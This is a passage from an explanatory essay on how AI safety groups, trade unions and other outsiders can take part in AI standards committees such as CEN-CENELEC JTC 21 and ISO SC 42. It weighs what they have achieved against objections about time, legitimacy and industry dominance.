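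| Work on a law, contract or audit | Lawyers or policy staff | Often a year or more | Helps decide whether anyone has to follow the standard |

National committees are more open than many people assume. Danish Standards says that anyone can take part through its committee. BSI says that the British committee sends its views to both SC 42 and JTC 21, so someone who joins it can work on international and European standards at once.

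Newcomers can sometimes have an effect quickly. Marečková, a Czech consultant who helps small businesses use AI, had never worked on standards before joining a JTC 21 working group. Ten days after she got access to its documents, the minutes recorded a definition she had proposed. Seven weeks later she submitted seven formal comments on the same draft through her national standards body. She describes a comment as a precise observation with a proposed correction, like a note on a contract. Her experience may not be typical, because an EU-backed fellowship gave her money and a mentor, and the organisation that ran it published her account. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees thought newcomers needed far longer.

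Outsiders can also write a complete specification before going to a formal body. Bell Laboratories developed the C programming language and Adobe developed the PDF file format before either became an ISO standard. JTC 1 lets approved organisations submit finished specifications directly to a vote of national bodies, and more than a hundred standards had passed this way by 2019.

A well-written proposal may not be enough. When Microsoft submitted its Open XML document format, it also placed experts on several national committees, according to Cihon. Few advocacy groups could do that. But a group of smaller companies had already won approval for a rival format, so a sponsor does not have to be large. MLCommons is now trying to get its work on AI benchmarks into an international standard, and argues that open benchmarks would let a start-up use the same tests as a large company.

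NIST's zero drafts give people without a committee seat an even earlier opening, by letting them help shape the first text. NIST staff collect suggestions from the public, write a preliminary text and offer it to a private standards body, which develops it under its own rules. The project began in 2025, and its first topics included testing methods and the documentation of AI models and data.

NIST also gets few enough comments to read them closely. It revised its plan for AI standards after receiving 57 comments (NIST, 2024). By comparison, JTC 21's group on risk management had to review more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of a single draft, according to ETUC.

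Advocates who prefer politics to drafting can work on the rules and contracts that give standards force. They could help Illinois decide what its auditors should check, or persuade a hospital to require a testing standard in its contracts. In Europe, they could try to change the rules for standards bodies. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that the Commission proposed reforms in October to speed up standard-setting and give smaller companies more representation. Civil society groups could ask lawmakers to give them more representation too.

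### What organised outsiders have achieved

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) has changed how JTC 21 works. In January 2023, the committee created a task group on inclusiveness at the joint initiative of ETUC and Small Business Standards. ETUC leads the group, and Cezara Popovici of the consumer organisation ANEC became its co-chair in 2025. ETUC's newsletter is one of the few regular public sources on the committee's confidential projects. ETUC (2025) announced a handbook on standardisation and a workshop to inform the risk management standard. ETUC receives an average of €366,000 a year from the EU for all its standards work, including work outside AI.

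ETUC's effect on the standards themselves is harder to trace. CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act* includes ETUC's account of its work on two drafts, one on risk management and one on quality management. ETUC's AI task force met on 13 June 2025, agreed on comments and sent them to the working group. ETUC does not name any resulting change there. The quality management draft later became EN 18286, so ETUC may have influenced a text with legal effect. Showing that it did would require comparing its comments with successive drafts, and the drafts are confidential.

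AI safety groups have also gained access to standards committees. SaferAI's head of standardisation, James Gealy, spent fifteen years in the space industry and now works on AI standards at JTC 21 and SC 42, mainly on risk management. SaferAI representatives attended JTC 21's November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen as members of national delegations. This shows that a small safety organisation can get into the committee, but it isn't evidence that SaferAI has changed a requirement.

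The work of the AI Standards Lab, a non-profit group that writes material for standards committees, is easier to trace, though the result was disappointing. In 2024 JTC 21 was planning a "risk catalogue", an annex listing sources of AI risk, the harm they might cause and possible safeguards. ETUC reported at the time that Koen Holtman, who works with the lab, had written a guide to help newcomers draft entries. The committee also used PLOT4ai, a free library of threats designed by the privacy engineer Isabel Barberá. The committee later set the contributions aside to finish the main risk management standard sooner, and planned to return to them in 2026.

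In 2024 the lab also published its own catalogue of risks and safeguards for general-purpose AI, so its work did not depend entirely on the committee. Anyone writing a standard can copy from the catalogue, because the lab put the text in the public domain.

In the United States, Tony Barrett and colleagues wrote guidance in 2022 on how NIST's AI Risk Management Framework could deal with catastrophic risks. In the final framework, NIST tells developers to stop development and deployment safely where such risks are present, until they can manage the risks. This is close to what Barrett's group wanted, but NIST consulted many people, and others may have asked for the same thing.

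Outsiders have won access, better procedures and some drafting work. But none of these accounts identifies a requirement that a company must now meet because a safety group or trade union asked for it, partly because of secrecy and partly because most of the standards are unfinished.

### Whether the time is better spent on laws or research

Five hours a week on a committee comes to about 250 hours a year, or more than six working weeks. A good researcher might use that time to solve a technical problem, and a good lobbyist might help pass a law that companies can't ignore. O'Keefe and colleagues concede in a footnote that safety researchers' time is very valuable and that they should not reallocate it lightly.

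One reply is that researchers don't have to attend, and the comment attributed to Cihon recommends that laboratories employ people to follow the committees and consult researchers only when a draft needs their knowledge. Another reply is that the committees are short of help. Commission officials told JTC 21 in November 2025 that its delays were largely due to a lack of technical expertise, and the working group on datasets was asking for more contributions. A competent person may make more difference there than by supporting a bill that already has many supporters.

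Cihon's 2019 report also recommends that advocates work on a standard only if it matters for advanced AI and companies' own interests would lead them to neglect it. By this test, advocates don't need to work on standards for self-driving cars, because car makers already have an interest in keeping their customers safe.

The objection still holds for unsolved problems. If nobody knows how to test whether people could lose control of a model, research on such a test is worth more than a seat on the committee that will eventually standardise it. The objection also holds for thresholds, where legislation would usually do more than standards.

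### Lending credit to weak rules

An advocate who takes part may make a weak standard look better than it is. The inclusiveness task group's survey shows how this can happen. ETUC and its partners wanted the survey to identify who was missing from JTC 21. But when Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that industry dominated the committee, the European Commission cited the survey as evidence that industry did not.

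The unions could hardly have prevented this by staying away, because the AI Act needs harmonised standards and JTC 21 would have written them anyway. Without the task group there would also have been less information about who takes part. But people inside a committee have less freedom to criticise it. According to the European Ombudsman's letter opening the inquiry, participants receive the minutes and the list of members but may not share them widely. Corporate Europe Observatory could publish what it found because it had no seat.

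Advocates can limit the danger by deciding in advance what a standards committee should not settle. The EESC, which represents employers, workers and civil society in the EU, does this for employment in *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*. It wants more public money for trade unions that take part in standard-setting, but insists that standards must not regulate workers' rights or collective bargaining. A safety group could similarly help write a test for dangerous abilities while opposing any clause that lets a standards committee decide how much risk is acceptable.

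### Who bears the burden

Suppose a careful developer spends $20 million a year on safety tests and a careless rival spends nothing. A new standard requires the tests plus $1 million of documentation. If the standard is voluntary and only the careful developer adopts it, the difference in their costs grows from $20 million to $21 million, and the public gets better records but no additional testing. If a law or enough customers require the standard, both companies pay $21 million and the careful developer no longer has a cost disadvantage.

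The objection is therefore strong against voluntary standards for expensive safety practices, but weak against enforced standards. It gives advocates a reason to work on the laws and contracts that enforce a standard while they work on its text. The amount of paperwork a standard adds also matters, because even developers that already behave well have to do it.

Cihon's point about leaders and followers supports arguments both for and against standards. If the greatest danger comes from the most capable models, raising the minimum for everyone else helps little at first. But other developers may later build models as capable as today's best, and by then a standard could have spread the leaders' precautions to them. This only works if those precautions were good enough.

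### Whether advocates can matter when companies outnumber them

Companies can pay more people to attend more meetings than advocates can, and this is unlikely to change. Advocates can make better use of their small numbers by focusing on a few clauses, such as the scope or a definition, and by working in small countries. Marečková and one other expert prepared the Czech comments on their draft, and the national standards body accepted them unchanged. She noted that most comments on the part about logging had come from a handful of large countries when the enquiry closed. At ISO, a small country's vote counts as much as Germany's, and two well-prepared people on a quiet committee might affect it.

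Advocates are most likely to influence a standard when companies have no strong view or disagree with each other. A few advocates are unlikely to win a requirement that would cost every major developer a great deal, because the companies can object in many countries at once. JTC 21's new timetable also sets strict deadlines for resolving comments, which leaves less time to persuade anyone. Advocates may do better to pursue contested requirements in a legislature, since voters outnumber companies.

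### Whether advocates have a better claim to decide

AI safety groups are unelected too, so if it is a problem that Microsoft's employees help decide what the law means in practice, it is also a problem when SaferAI's employees do. Safety advocates may be less interested in profit, but they have their own priorities. A group that worries mainly about human extinction could use up committee time that a disability organisation wanted to spend on preventing discrimination. Advocates also have funders. Cihon's report acknowledges money from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports work on risks to human survival.

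Some advocates have a better claim to influence standards than others. ETUC answers to national trade unions, whose members can replace their leaders, while a research group like the AI Standards Lab has no comparable membership. Fort suggests that government safety institutes should contribute to standards because they combine technical expertise with a public mandate. Their staff answer to elected governments, but only those of their own countries.

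Advocates can respond by following the rules they want for companies. They can name their employers and funders, argue for their proposals in public and leave decisions about acceptable risk to elected governments. The comment attributed to Cihon also asks participants to publish what they submit. CEN and CENELEC's copyright policy generally allows contributors to keep using their own text, as long as this doesn't harm the use of the joint work, so advocates can publish their submissions without waiting for the committees to become more open.
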